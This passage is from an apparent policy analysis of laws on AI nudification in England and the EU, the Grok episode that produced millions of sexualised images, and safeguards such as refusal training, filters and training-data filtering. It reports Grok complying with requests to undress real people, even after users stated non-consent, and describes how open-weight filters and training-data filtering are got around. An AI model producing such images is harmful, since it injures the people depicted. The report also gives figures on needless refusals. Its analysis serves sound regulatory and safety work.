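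A deployer, who uses a system under their own authority, breaks the rule only by using it for the purpose of making prohibited material. Someone who asks a poorly protected editor for a new background and accidentally gets a nude does not break it. Alexandersson (2026) writes in *EU reglerar nu vad AI får skapa* that generating such an image on a home computer directly breaches the AI Act. That is hard to reconcile with Article 2(10), which exempts individuals from deployers' duties when they use AI for purely personal, non-professional activity. Conventus Law notes that, under Commission guidelines on labelling AI content, the exemption doesn't protect someone who shares a deepfake of a mayor on social media to criticise policy. The exemption fits an image that never leaves its maker's computer much better. That case has to be covered by national criminal law, where it punishes creation.

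### How good the safeguards have to be

Recital 12 lists measures a provider could take. Before release, the provider can clean the training data and train the model to refuse certain requests. Once people are using the system, the provider can check prompts and outputs, filter content, restrict what users may do, look for signs of abuse and let people report misuse. Paul Weiss, a law firm, advises providers to start with training-data filtering, classifiers on inputs and outputs, and content moderation. Of the recital's measures, only data cleaning and refusal training change a model's weights, so someone who downloads the weights can run them without most of the others. The recital's list is not exhaustive, so a provider could also rely on concept erasure or unlearning.

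Under the recital, adequate preventive measures must match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the prohibited output or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. The article itself requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" it. Courts use recitals to interpret an article but not to override it, so a provider whose safeguards sometimes fail can cite the recital, but a court may still find the safeguards inadequate. Seck and Maier had warned that no technical measure can fully prevent these images, and had asked legislators to specify how effective a safeguard must be. The final text does not specify a failure rate or a test.

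The state of the art also depends on which models are compared. A developer that releases open weights cannot offer all the safeguards of a hosted service. Under the recital, measures should be "reasonable for the specific AI system", which suggests comparing open releases with one another. But the second condition is not relative. If every open model's safeguards fail easily, a developer can match the best of them and still not sufficiently reduce the likelihood of abuse. Whether a safeguard survives further training is therefore likely to matter in a dispute over an open release. Unlike section 66I, Article 5 does not expressly put the burden of proof on the defendant, but the word "demonstrably" means that a provider without test results is in a weak position.

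The limit on technical modification could help open-weight developers most. Recital 12 requires providers to consider only those foreseeable ways around their safeguards that involve no significant technical modification. Rewording a prompt is clearly not a significant modification, and switching off a filter by changing one line of code probably isn't either. Retraining the whole model clearly is. Adapters are harder to classify because making one involves training, but installing one that somebody else made may take a few clicks. The regulation doesn't specify whether the test applies to the work of making the adapter or of installing it.

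An existing threshold for fine-tuning is little help in deciding which changes developers must anticipate. According to Technology's Legal Edge, Commission guidelines on general-purpose models presume that someone has changed a model significantly if they use more than a third of the original training compute. That threshold determines when a modifier takes on a model provider's duties, which is a separate issue. If a court applied it here, almost no adapter would be a significant modification, and developers would have to anticipate nearly all fine-tuning. Computing power is also a poor measure of how much a model has changed. Technology's Legal Edge describes institutions whose fine-tuning quickly and materially changed a model's abilities, even though the training set was not particularly large.

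Recital 12 gives open-source developers a limited allowance, which concerns correction after somebody has got around a safeguard. Corrective measures must be reasonable given how the provider released the system, so a developer that cannot recall a downloaded file does not have to. It might still have to publish a corrected version or stop distributing the faulty one. The allowance does not excuse weak safeguards at release. Alexandersson notes that the AI Act's usual exemption for open-source software does not apply to practices banned under Article 5.

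On 2 December the European Commission published draft guidelines on the two bans. The draft is open for comment until 8 January 2027 and will supplement the existing guidelines on Article 5, according to the Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. The Commission describes the existing guidelines as non-binding, with authoritative interpretation left to the EU's Court of Justice, so even a final version of the new ones will not conclusively settle how the ban applies to open weights and adapters.

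National authorities and the Commission's AI Office enforce the ban, and people can also complain to them or go to court. The maximum fine for most companies is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized enterprises, it is whichever is lower (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). A company with a turnover of €1 billion could therefore face a fine of up to €70 million. A small nudification business with a turnover of €1 million could face at most €70,000, which might not deter it if it is profitable. Being ordered off the market may be a greater threat.

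### Consent does not show in the picture

Even a perfect check of a finished image cannot establish by itself whether creating it was an offence. A classifier can estimate whether the image shows exposed breasts or a sexual act, but it cannot determine whether the woman in it agreed, and usually cannot determine who she is or whether she exists. Suppose two people use the same editor and get identical files. One made the image at the request of the woman it shows, and the other is her former partner, who used a holiday photograph without asking. Only the former partner has committed a creation offence in England. If the model had invented the woman, and she resembled nobody, no one's consent would be needed.

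Child abuse images are different because consent is irrelevant and point (bb) does not require an identifiable child. A classifier may misjudge someone's age, but most of the evidence it needs is in the picture.

For images of adults, developers have to use substitutes for consent. They can block all realistic nudity, but this also blocks lawful erotic art and pornography of invented people. They can block nude edits of uploaded photographs, but this also stops people from making such edits of themselves, and it doesn't cover celebrities whose faces the model can already generate. They can block a list of famous names, but this doesn't protect private people such as classmates or colleagues.

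The remaining option is to ask for proof of consent. Where a system's purpose is to make intimate images of real people, Recital 12 expects the provider to distribute it in a way that allows consent to be reliably collected and demonstrated. Mantzarlis (2026), in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*, found that nine of the ten most-visited nudification sites were still accessible in Germany and Italy on the morning the ban began. In October they had received 6.3 million visits from the EU. Their main precaution appeared to be checkboxes and pop-up warnings asking users to confirm that they had consent.

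Mantzarlis also tested ten sites with a realistic picture of a person who doesn't exist. None rejected it because of its content, eight started undressing it without payment, and six displayed a nude result for free. This shows how readily the sites process a stranger's picture, but it can't prove a breach, because an invented person can't give or refuse consent. A test with a real person who had agreed couldn't easily prove one either, since the site could say that consent existed. Mantzarlis suggests letting regulators see fully how the sites process uploads, or creating a legal safe harbour for tests with donated images of real people.

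A stronger check could compare the uploaded photograph with an identity document and a live video of the person agreeing. It would stop most people who only have someone's holiday picture. It would also create records linking people's legal names to sexual images of themselves, which hackers could steal. Seck and Maier warn that consent verification could put sex workers and other vulnerable people at particular risk. When a model runs on a user's own computer, nobody else can carry out the check.

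### Six cases

The table applies both laws to six kinds of product or activity involving images of adults. The outcomes are readings of the laws' text, because courts have not yet interpreted most of it.

| Case | Section 66I | Article 5(1)(ba) |
|---|---|---|
| Nudification site | Offence | Banned |
| Open-weight editor with a removable filter | Probably no offence | Probably banned if the filter is its only safeguard |
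| Adapter for nudity in general | Depends on how its maker presents it | Depends on whether it counts as an AI system |
| Adapter of one real person | Offence if the circumstances point to sexual use | Unclear, for the same reason |
| Base model with no safeguards | Probably no offence | Probably banned if released as a working system |
| Safety researcher | Some risk, with no specific defence | Mostly exempt before a system's release |

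**Nudification site.** The site's menu is good evidence of its purpose. An operator who offers to remove the clothes from any uploaded photograph, and only requires users to tick a box, has not taken all reasonable steps. The EU ban also applies to operators outside the Union who offer the service within it. England's law covers acts abroad only if they are committed by British nationals or companies, so prosecutors would have to treat a foreign operator's supply to English users as taking place in England. Mantzarlis found that at least two sites sent photographs to a model they labelled as Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The site operator is the provider of the nudification service. Whether Alibaba has any responsibility depends on what it released and with which safeguards, as in the next case.

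**Open-weight editor with a removable filter.** A company publishes an editor that changes clothes and backgrounds, with a separate program that blocks nude results. In England, a reasonable person would probably see this as an ordinary editor, so the case against the company would fail. The EU test is harder to pass. If users can delete the filter in a minute and then make a nude image of anyone in a photograph, the result is foreseeable and reproducible, and deleting the filter is hardly a significant modification. The company would have a stronger defence if it had also removed the ability to generate nudity from the weights, so that users had to retrain the model to restore it. That defence would depend on how much training this takes and whether someone else has already published an adapter that does it.

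If someone trains an adapter on pictures of consenting nude models and publishes it for making nude images of invented adults, prosecutors in England would have to show that the adapter was for making images of real people. Sample pictures of undressed celebrities, or instructions for using it with photographs, could be enough. The maker would then struggle to prove the defence, because an adapter file cannot check what its user does.

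In the EU, the first difficulty is whether an adapter file is an AI system. The AI Act treats a model as a component that becomes a system when someone adds further parts, such as a user interface, and an adapter is less than a complete model. Alexandersson considers someone who makes a LoRA for undressing people to be the provider of a banned system, and considers sharing the file illegal. But he also writes that it is not self-evident that the ban covers weights in the same way, which makes his conclusion about LoRAs less certain. English law avoids this difficulty because "information in electronic form" plainly includes an adapter.

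An adapter trained only on ordinary photographs of an actress may produce only portraits when used with a well-filtered base model. Combined with an adapter for nudity, it can produce fake nudes of her. Each maker can then say that the other supplied the missing part. The English definition addresses this by including things that facilitate the creation of an image, but the prosecution still has to prove purpose. A request from a customer who wanted nudes, or the file's presence in a collection devoted to pornography, would be strong evidence of purpose, while its presence on a fan site for film posters would be weak evidence. In the EU, someone who packages both adapters with a base model and a simple interface has clearly put together a system, but the text is much harder to apply to two people who upload the adapters separately.

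**Base model with no safeguards.** The two laws differ most clearly in this case. A company trains an image model on unfiltered pictures from the web and publishes it for general use. Section 66I does not require makers of general-purpose software to add safeguards, and the company does not need the defence if nobody can prove that the model was for fake nudes. The EU's second route directly targets the lack of safeguards. It fits an editor better than a generator that works only from text. For a text-only generator, the ban would most easily apply to famous people the model can already depict. If the company released only the weights, it could also argue that it had published a model and not a system. The ban does not apply while the company keeps the model in development, because recital 12 expressly allows providers to develop the technical capability.

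**Safety researcher.** A researcher fine-tunes an open model to test whether its safeguards survive. This adapts a thing, but the researcher can say that the purpose was to measure a safeguard, and a reasonable person who saw the study plan might agree. That argument is weaker if the researcher publishes the altered weights. The crime-prevention defence may help, as may working for Ofcom. In the EU, the AI Act exempts research and testing on a system before its release, except testing in real-world conditions. For systems already on the market, recital 13 mentions red-teaming only in connection with child abuse material. A researcher who uses a stranger's photograph to test for nude edits could therefore be accused of using the system for the banned purpose. Using photographs of consenting volunteers avoids that problem in both jurisdictions.

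### The objections of AlgorithmWatch and EDRi

Two digital rights organisations have made the most detailed criticisms of the EU ban. AlgorithmWatch supported the ban but worried about open-source developers. In its April policy brief, *Addition to the AI Act*, Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann (2026) argued that nobody can guarantee that users won't get around a safeguard, so the law should hold providers liable only if they failed to take adequate precautions. They also argued that anyone who strips the safeguards from a model and builds an application on it should be responsible for the new system. Koever (2026), in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*, describes the worry behind this, which is that if developers were liable for every misuse, open research would suffer and a few large companies would control the market.

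The final text meets much of this objection. It requires adequate safeguards instead of perfect ones and disregards significant modifications. Koever reads it as treating a deliberately modified open model as a new system, for which the modifier is liable. But making the modifier liable doesn't automatically release the original developer. AlgorithmWatch would exempt only systems that take "considerable effort" to bypass, so the dispute becomes an empirical one about how much effort it takes to remove a safeguard. If it takes an afternoon on a home computer, that standard gives the developer little protection.

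Shultz and colleagues recommend extending the ban to the misuse of open-weight models and to sites that place links to nudification tools beside women's biographies. For someone whose picture is already on such a site, it matters little whether the original developer or a later modifier was at fault. A modifier may also be anonymous and impossible to fine.

EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups, was more critical. Its *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint position with Amnesty International, AlgorithmWatch and others, objected partly to the procedure. Article 112 of the AI Act already provides for yearly reviews of the list of banned practices, but legislators added the ban to a bill meant to simplify the Act and delay some of its duties. In EDRi's view, they did so without properly consulting the people affected. According to recital 10 of the regulation, the spread of these systems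 since the Act was adopted made a change necessary. That explains the hurry but doesn't address the complaint about consultation, which in turn doesn't show that the rule itself is wrong.

EDRi also argued that the ban focuses too much on body parts and on whether a person is identifiable, when the real wrong is the lack of consent. This is less convincing, because the final rule does require consent, and it needs a way to distinguish pictures of real people from pictures of invented people, who cannot consent. A stronger point is that European companies can develop systems banned in the EU and sell them elsewhere. The English offence leaves less room for this because it covers British companies' acts abroad.

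The most serious objection comes from EDRi, which expects providers to filter too much and block lawful material, at the expense of sex workers, consensual sexual expression, information about sexual health, and research. The regulation addresses this concern, at least in its text. Recital 12 excludes nudes of people who are not identifiable, images made with consent, and medical and clothes-fitting applications, and recital 14 describes the bans as "closely tailored".

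These exclusions limit what the law prohibits, but they don't require providers to offer what remains legal. A provider risks a large fine if it allows unlawful nudes, but faces no penalty under this ban for blocking all nudes. Blocking them all is also the cheapest way to comply, since software cannot detect whether the person shown has consented. AlgorithmWatch proposes that apps must obtain consent whenever they create images of real people, with exceptions for art and satire. This would not remove the incentive to block legal images, and it would require consent even for harmless edits, such as brightening a group photograph in which one person cannot be reached.

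## Refusal training and filters on requests and outputs

A company that runs an image model on its own servers can train it to refuse abusive requests, and can filter requests, uploaded photographs and finished pictures. Each safeguard sometimes lets abuse through and sometimes blocks a lawful picture, and reducing one kind of error usually increases the other.

### What each check examines

Developers teach a model to refuse by training it on requests paired with the responses they want, until it declines prohibited requests and answers the rest. A runtime filter blocks the request or withholds the image without changing the model. The filter is often a classifier (a model trained to sort inputs into categories).

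Suppose a user uploads a colleague's holiday photograph and asks for her clothes to be removed. A request filter checks only the text. The crudest filters use a list of banned terms, which misses paraphrases and may block a charity's request for a breast cancer leaflet. A trained classifier evaluates the whole sentence and should catch this request easily. A request to put her in beachwear would be harder to classify, because a swimwear shop might ask for the same thing.

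A filter on the uploaded photograph can look for nudity, a child or a famous face, but it has little to detect in an ordinary snapshot of a colleague. A filter on the finished image examines the generated nude, however the user worded the request. If this filter also has the original photograph, it can detect that a clothed person has been made naked.

A plain diffusion model can't refuse, because it can only output a picture. Training it to return a blank square for certain prompts would change what it draws, which is closer to concept erasure. Refusal suits systems in which a language model handles the request. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) describes image generation as "embedded natively" in GPT-4o, a model that processes text and images together. Such a model can reply in words instead of drawing. It can also assess the instruction and the photograph together, which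 matters because each may look harmless alone. For example, it should refuse a request to put the pupil in a school portrait into beachwear. Even this model must rely on what the user says about whether an adult in a photograph agreed to the edit.

### Misses and false alarms

A classifier usually gives each input a score, and the operator chooses the threshold at which to block it. A lower threshold catches more abuse but also blocks more lawful content, such as swimwear, medical pictures and paintings.

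Adding a further check also increases needless refusals. OpenAI (2025) tested GPT-4o's image generation on thousands of synthetic conversations, some with uploaded pictures. With only the prompt and output filters running, the rate of unsafe output was 3.1% and the rate of needless refusals was 10.1%. Adding the chat model's own refusals lowered the first rate to 2.5% but raised the second to 17.0%. In another of the company's tests, unsafe output fell from 4.5% to 2.9% and needless refusals rose from 5.9% to 14.4%.

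In OpenAI's synthetic test, the chat model's refusals caught about a fifth of what the filters had missed, and in the other test they caught just over a third. This is a much smaller gain than if the checks made mistakes independently, in which case two checks that each missed 10% of abusive requests would together miss only 1%. One likely reason for the smaller gain is that a request worded well enough to get past one check often gets past the next. The figures cover several kinds of prohibited image and come from deliberately difficult tests, so they are not error rates for intimate images in everyday use.

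In everyday use, false alarms can greatly outnumber the abusive requests that a filter stops. A service might receive a million requests a day, 1,000 of them abusive. If its filter misses 3% of the abusive requests and wrongly blocks 1% of the others, it stops 970 abusive requests, lets 30 through and blocks 9,990 acceptable ones, about ten for every abusive request it stops. An operator can reduce false alarms by using the strictest threshold only when someone uploads a photograph of a real person, because those requests carry most of the risk.

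### What Grok produced

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, which also owned the social network X at the time. In August 2025, according to AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), xAI introduced a mode on Grok's website that let users generate adult content, including full nudity. Grok also had an account on X. Anyone could reply to a stranger's photograph and ask the account to alter it, and Grok would post the result publicly.

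Requests to undress people increased during December. They surged after Musk shared a picture of himself in a bikini on 31 December, Conger, Freedman and Thompson reported in the New York Times (*Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, 2026). Grok posted over 4.4 million images in the nine days from that date, up from 311,762 in the previous nine.

Several groups estimated how many of the images were sexual. Conger and colleagues published the newspaper's estimate and one from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group. AI Forensics, a European research organisation, had already collected a sample. Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reported a count by the deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh.

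| Estimate | Period | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times | 31 December to 8 January | Two AI models sorted 525,000 images from 1 to 7 January, and reviewers checked a selection | At least 1.8 million sexualised images of women, or 41% of the total |
| CCDH | 29 December to 8 January | Random sample of 20,000 images, scaled up | About 3 million sexualised images of men, women or children, or 65% |
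| AI Forensics | 25 December to 1 January | 20,000 images collected without selecting for content | 53% showed people in minimal attire, and 81% of those were women |
| Oh | 24 hours in early January | Analysis of images posted by the Grok account | About 6,700 sexually suggestive or undressed images an hour |

The two largest estimates differ partly because CCDH included men and children, and counted anyone in underwear or swimwear. CCDH found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample, from which it estimated a total of more than 23,000. Because it found so few of these images, sampling error alone gives a plausible range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000.

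None of these figures is a count of non-consensual images. According to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*, CCDH did not examine the original photographs or the prompts, or determine whether anyone had consented. Its total could include images that people requested of themselves, and images of people who don't exist. AI Forensics found that 95% of the messages mentioning Grok were replies to other people's posts, which suggests that a large share of the requests involved someone else's picture. The End Violence Against Women Coalition (2026) goes too far in saying that Grok victimised around three million women and children, because CCDH counted images, and one person can appear in many.

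The methods also show that the images were easy to detect. The Times article links to an openly published object detector and to OpenAI's moderation service. CCDH's classifier achieved an F1 score of 95%, according to Red Hot Cyber's *The Grok scandal* (2026). F1 combines the share of flagged images that really are sexualised with the share of sexualised images that the classifier flags. xAI could have run a similar check before Grok posted anything, though a filter that missed 3% of the 1.8 million images in the Times estimate would still have let 54,000 through.

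AI Forensics found that Grok complied with simple, direct requests, so users didn't need to get around any safeguards. The episode is therefore better evidence about a hosted model with weak safeguards than about the limits of good ones. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites reporting that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. The service had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users by the end of that year.

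### What X changed

On 8 January X restricted the Grok account's image generation to paying users. AI Forensics calculated that verified users had made 22% of the images before the restriction and nearly all afterwards. The number of images fell sharply, although the model could still generate the same kinds of images. About a week later X announced that the account would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, even for paying users.

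The share of images showing people in minimal attire fell from about half to below 10% by 13 or 14 January. X announced its block only around then, so the announcement can't explain the whole fall. The company may have introduced the block earlier than it said, or the charge may have driven away people who had joined in because making the images was free and popular.

The block was also narrow. Conger and colleagues found that Grok now largely ignored requests for bikinis but still produced images of women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. Material already online was slow to disappear. Holyrood's *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month according to research* reports that 29 of the 101 images of children in CCDH's sample were still public on 15 January.

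X's new restrictions did not apply to Grok's own website and app, where users could generate images in private. AI Forensics examined 2,000 conversations with Grok and found that the overwhelming majority of the content showed nudity or sexual activity. It reported some of the material to French regulators because the people in it might be minors. In June, Wired found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician still accessible on the site, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026). Public guides explained how to get around the restrictions. In its stock market filing, SpaceX, another Musk company, put Grok's legal risks at more than €460 million.

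*UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (The News International, 2026) cites a Reuters finding that Grok still generated sexualised images after users had said that the people shown did not consent. Software normally can't establish whether someone has consented, but these users had stated the lack of consent in their requests, which makes the failure harder to excuse. A model trained to refuse such requests, or a simple text filter, could have blocked them.

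### Where the investigations stand

Ofcom, the British communications regulator, contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation under the Online Safety Act a week later. The Act requires social networks to assess the risk of illegal content, take proportionate measures to keep users from encountering it, and remove it quickly. The investigation covers only X. Ofcom (2026) explained in February that the Act generally doesn't cover images that a chatbot makes in a private exchange, unless they are pornographic, in which case the service must check users' ages. Ofcom therefore could not investigate the standalone Grok service for creating illegal images, even though the Act could cover the same images if Grok posted them on X.

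Ofcom researchers planned to audit X and Grok in February and March using accounts and devices that the regulator controlled, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of regulatory decisions. Ofcom had also found that unverified accounts could still access some age-restricted pornography on X, a problem not directly related to the Grok reports. After X fixed this, Ofcom narrowed the case on 14 October to illegal content, setting aside the duties on protecting children from harmful content.

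Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) lists the case as open, with another update due before the end of the year. If Ofcom finds reasonable grounds to believe that X broke the law, it must issue a provisional notice and let the company respond before making a final decision. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The outcome may not settle how well an image model itself should refuse requests, because the remaining duties concern what people encounter on X.

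In February the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces Britain's data protection law, began a separate investigation into how X and xAI had developed and deployed Grok. The office is considering whether they used personal data lawfully and had safeguards against harmful manipulated images.

The European Commission opened its own case on 26 January under the Digital Services Act (DSA), which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. It had not reached a decision by 3 December. Vergnolle points out that X had not assessed Grok in any of its three annual risk reports, and that in one it classed the spread of child abuse material as a low risk. AI Forensics notes that X did name generative AI as a significant source of risk in its reports, which makes leaving out its own chatbot harder to defend.

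Vergnolle asks whether Europe needed a new ban on nudification or only had to enforce the DSA. Stronger enforcement could have brought earlier action on X. But AI Forensics reads the DSA as excluding Grok's website and apps, where the most explicit images were. Vergnolle reads it more broadly and argues that each version of Grok is either part of X's service or a related system that X should have assessed. Until the Commission or a court settles this, the new ban has a clear advantage for nude images because it applies to the AI system wherever the user receives the result. Most of the bikini pictures on X fall outside the ban's definition, so it does much less about them.

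Governments elsewhere also acted in January. French authorities opened an investigation on 2 January, Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok on 12 January, and California's attorney general began an investigation on 14 January.

### Safeguards in other hosted models

OpenAI publishes system cards, which describe a model's tests and safeguards. According to *ChatGPT Images 2.0*, safety classifiers check the request before it reaches the image model. A separate monitoring model, trained to reason about OpenAI's policies, then checks the input text and pictures and the output image before the user sees it. In *ChatGPT Images 2.5*, a language model does the first policy check instead, and OpenAI also trained the monitor to consider the intent behind a prompt. Intent matters most in editing, where an abuser and a fashion retailer may use the same words.

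*Grok’d*, by the Centre for Information Resilience, which investigates online abuse, compares Grok with ChatGPT and Google's image model, Nano Banana. It notes that ChatGPT filters unsafe prompts and labels its images as AI-made, and that Google prohibits sexually explicit content on Nano Banana and embeds watermarks in its images. Both have been "far less visibly abused at scale", which the Centre takes as a sign that even basic safeguards can work.

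The word "visibly" matters because Grok posted its images in public, where researchers could count them, while ChatGPT and Gemini return pictures to the user in private. Ding and colleagues cite a Wired investigation that found people had used both ChatGPT and Gemini to edit photographs of women to show them in bikinis. The comparison suggests that filters help, but part of the difference must come from how each service delivers its images. Labels and watermarks may help people recognise or trace a fake, but they don't stop anyone from making it.

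Filtering is also much harder for a service that permits nudes of invented adults, because it has to determine whether the person shown is real, while a service that forbids all nudity can block every nude result. Grok's adult mode created this problem for xAI, and Ding and colleagues report that other companies have begun adding similar modes to their chatbots.

Hosted services can also act against users. The Centre for Information Resilience found that prolific posters posted a substantial share of the abuse it collected on 7 January. It also identified full or partial location data for 20 of the worst repeat offenders' accounts. Suspending repeat offenders reduces abuse without making the filter stricter for everyone else.

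### The same safeguards in a download

A developer can package the same filters with an open-weight model, but users can turn them off, as the 2022 release of Stable Diffusion showed.

A filter packaged with an image program can still reduce casual misuse. It blocks nude images that the user didn't ask for, and it stops people who never change the settings or don't know how. In the Grok episode, charging for the feature sharply reduced the number of images, which is some indirect evidence that small obstacles matter. The comparison is loose because payment also ties a request to a card and an account, which a filter on a home computer doesn't do.

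This benefit shrinks once somebody publishes a copy without the filter, because others can download it. The operator of a nudification app can also remove the filter once for thousands of customers who have no technical skill. The filter still hinders people who happen to have the original version, but it does little to stop anyone looking for a nudification tool.

Packaged filters are more useful when a business runs an open model on its own servers, because its customers can't remove the filter. The same applies to public demonstrations of open models that run on a computer the user doesn't control. A small firm may lack the staff and data to build a good classifier, so a developer that supplies one makes responsible use easier. But a developer is unlikely to meet the EU standard of reasonable and adequate safeguards with only a filter that users can easily remove.

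A downloaded model keeps its refusal training, and no ordinary setting turns it off. But many open image systems combine a language model that reads the request with a separate network that generates the image. If the developer has trained only the language model to refuse, the image network can still produce a nude, and the user controls how the two are connected.

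## Removing sexual images from the training data

Dataset filtering removes sexual images from the training data so that the model never learns to make them. Someone who downloads the model then has no output filter to switch off. How well this works depends on how many sexual images the filtering misses and on what the model can combine from the remaining images.

### How a filter sorts a billion images

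Training sets are too large for people to check by hand, so developers automate the work:

1. A classifier gives each image a score, usually between 0 and 1, for how likely it is to be sexual.
2. The developer chooses a threshold.
3. A program drops every image that scores above the threshold, along with its caption.
4. The developer trains the model on the rest.

Suppose a developer starts with one billion images, of which 2%, or 20 million, are nude. A filter that catches 98% of the nude images removes 19.6 million and leaves 400,000. If it also wrongly flags 1% of the other 980 million, it discards 9.8 million harmless images, a third of everything it removes. Lowering the threshold for flagging an image might catch 99.5% of the nude images and leave only 100,000. But if the filter then wrongly flagged 5% of the others, the developer would lose 49 million harmless images.

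In the first case, nudes fall from 2% of the dataset to about 0.04%, which may or may not be few enough. The images the classifier misses also probably include a higher proportion of paintings, partly hidden bodies and poor photographs than the ones it catches, so the model would learn about nudity from an unrepresentative sample.

Developers who filter images by a detector's score have to choose the threshold themselves, because the scores have no clear dividing line between safe and explicit images. *MONET* (2026), which describes an open dataset for training image models, used three nudity detectors and set one of the thresholds by hand. Its sample images, arranged by score, changed gradually from clearly safe to explicit. LAION (2024), a non-profit that compiles open training data, looked through images and chose a threshold of 0.45 for removing most sexual content. Removing the images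 above that score reduced its collection by 3%. *Haste Makes Waste?* (2026), a paper on training a faster image model, used a threshold of 0.2, described it as conservative, and kept over 90% of a smaller LAION collection.

### What a model can combine

A diffusion model can draw a scene that appears nowhere in its training data. It learns features that recur across many pictures, and the words of a request determine which ones appear together. Someone who asks for a giraffe in a business suit will probably get one, even if the training data showed giraffes and suits only in separate pictures. This ability is much of what makes image models useful.

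Researchers have tested whether image models can generate combinations that were left out of their training data. *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (2026) listed every pairing of two visual properties, trained models on some of the pairings and tested them on the rest. Training on more distinct pairings helped more than adding images of the same ones. *Test-Time Compositional Generalization in Diffusion Models via Concept Discovery* (2026) found evidence that trained models already encode combinations absent from their training data, as long as they have learned the parts.

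A developer can't rely on removing only the prohibited images, because a model trained on images of nude adults and clothed children may be able to combine the two. It can also put an actress's face on a nude body without having been trained on fake nudes. To prevent this, the developer has to remove one of the kinds of image the model would combine, and which kind it removes determines who is protected.

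Removing nudity from the training data helps protect both adults and children. But nudity is the hardest kind of content to define, and removing it discards the largest amount of lawful material.

Child-safety groups recommend removing images of children from any dataset that includes adult sexual content. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI, Meta and Google have pledged to follow these groups' recommendations. Removing images of children does not protect adults from synthetic intimate images.

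**Identity.** A developer could remove pictures of famous people, which would make it harder for a text-only generator to depict them. This wouldn't protect anyone from an image editor, which gets the face from the uploaded photograph. Of the three kinds of filtering, only filtering by nudity does much to limit nudification tools.

A more drastic option is to remove all images of people from the training data. Creţu and colleagues describe a model trained this way. Its developers could not get it to produce any pictures of people, even harmless ones, so few customers would want it.

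### A test with children wearing glasses

Creţu and colleagues ran the most direct test of filtering by children. They define concept filtering as removing a chosen set of concepts from the training data so that an unwanted concept becomes very difficult to generate. To measure difficulty, they count attempts. If one attempt succeeds with probability r, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

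1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

and the score is the smallest n for which this reaches 95%.

Researchers first compared more than 20 ways of detecting children in captioned pictures. On a set of nearly 10,000 images, the best method found 93.9% of the pictures with children but wrongly flagged 35% of those without. On a second set, the best method found 92.4% of the pictures with children and wrongly flagged 13.3% of those without. Captions alone were unreliable because many don't mention the child in the picture. At these rates, a filter would miss millions of children in a dataset of billions of images.

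The team then trained image models from scratch, with and without the filter, on datasets of 2.3 million and 34.3 million images. Because generating abuse images is a crime, they used a harmless substitute, a child wearing glasses. Glasses, like nudity, change how a person looks, and a model can learn the concept separately from the concept of a child. Human raters judged the results.

Filtering made the target only slightly harder to produce. The model trained on the smaller filtered dataset needed 12 attempts to reach a 95% chance of at least one success, which implies that more than one image in five succeeded. The model trained on the larger one needed nine. When a program refined the requests, the two models needed nine and seven attempts. The children in the filtered models' pictures looked six and a half to eight years older. Creţu and colleagues conclude that filtering gives limited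 protection to models that stay on a company's servers and none to open-weight models, because further training can restore the missing concept.

The team estimates that these filters left about 9,800 pictures of children in the smaller dataset and 519,000 in the larger one, or roughly 0.6% and 2% of the remaining pictures. The nudes in the worked example above made up only 0.04%. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a much better filter would also fail against someone who can only type requests. Creţu and colleagues also acknowledge that abuse images are more complicated than pictures of a child in glasses. Their study covered only pictures with faces, many of which showed no body, and any bodies were clothed. But they expect models trained on more data to generalise better, which would make the missing combination easier to generate.

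### The abuse images in LAION-5B

LAION released its largest dataset, LAION-5B, in March 2022. It is a list of 5.86 billion links to pictures on the web, with captions taken from the pages where they appear. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) reports that the developers of Stable Diffusion, Midjourney and Google's Imagen all disclosed training their models on parts of it. LAION had filtered the list for child abuse material before releasing it.

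The filters had missed some child sexual abuse images. In *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (December 2023), Thiel compared the images' digital fingerprints, or hashes, with those of known abuse images, then used classifiers and similarity searches to find new candidates. This turned up more than 3,000 suspected images, 1,008 of which made up the reported total, according to 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online After Being ‘Cleaned’*. The images came from mainstream social networks as well as adult video sites, according to Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*.

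LAION withdrew the dataset the same month and published a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, in August 2024. It matched its list of links against more than 16 million hashes from the Internet Watch Foundation and its Canadian counterpart, along with hashes from Thiel, and removed 2,236 links without opening any of them. LAION treats that number as an upper limit because many of the links were probably dead, but the limit applies only to material that these organisations had already catalogued, since a hash can't identify a new image. LAION concluded that filters alone were not reliable enough and urged other dataset builders to use such hash lists as well.

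The 2,236 links made up less than 0.00004% of the dataset. Removing them matters to the children in the pictures, whose abuse nobody should use as training material. But it probably did very little to limit what a model can generate, because a model can combine what it learns from other pictures. LAION's stricter version, which uses the 0.45 cut-off and drops 176 million links, is more important for that purpose.

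The clean-up also came after people had copied the old list and developers had trained models on it, and LAION could not recall those copies or models. Kamachee and colleagues note that some of the models are still in common use.

### Stable Diffusion 2

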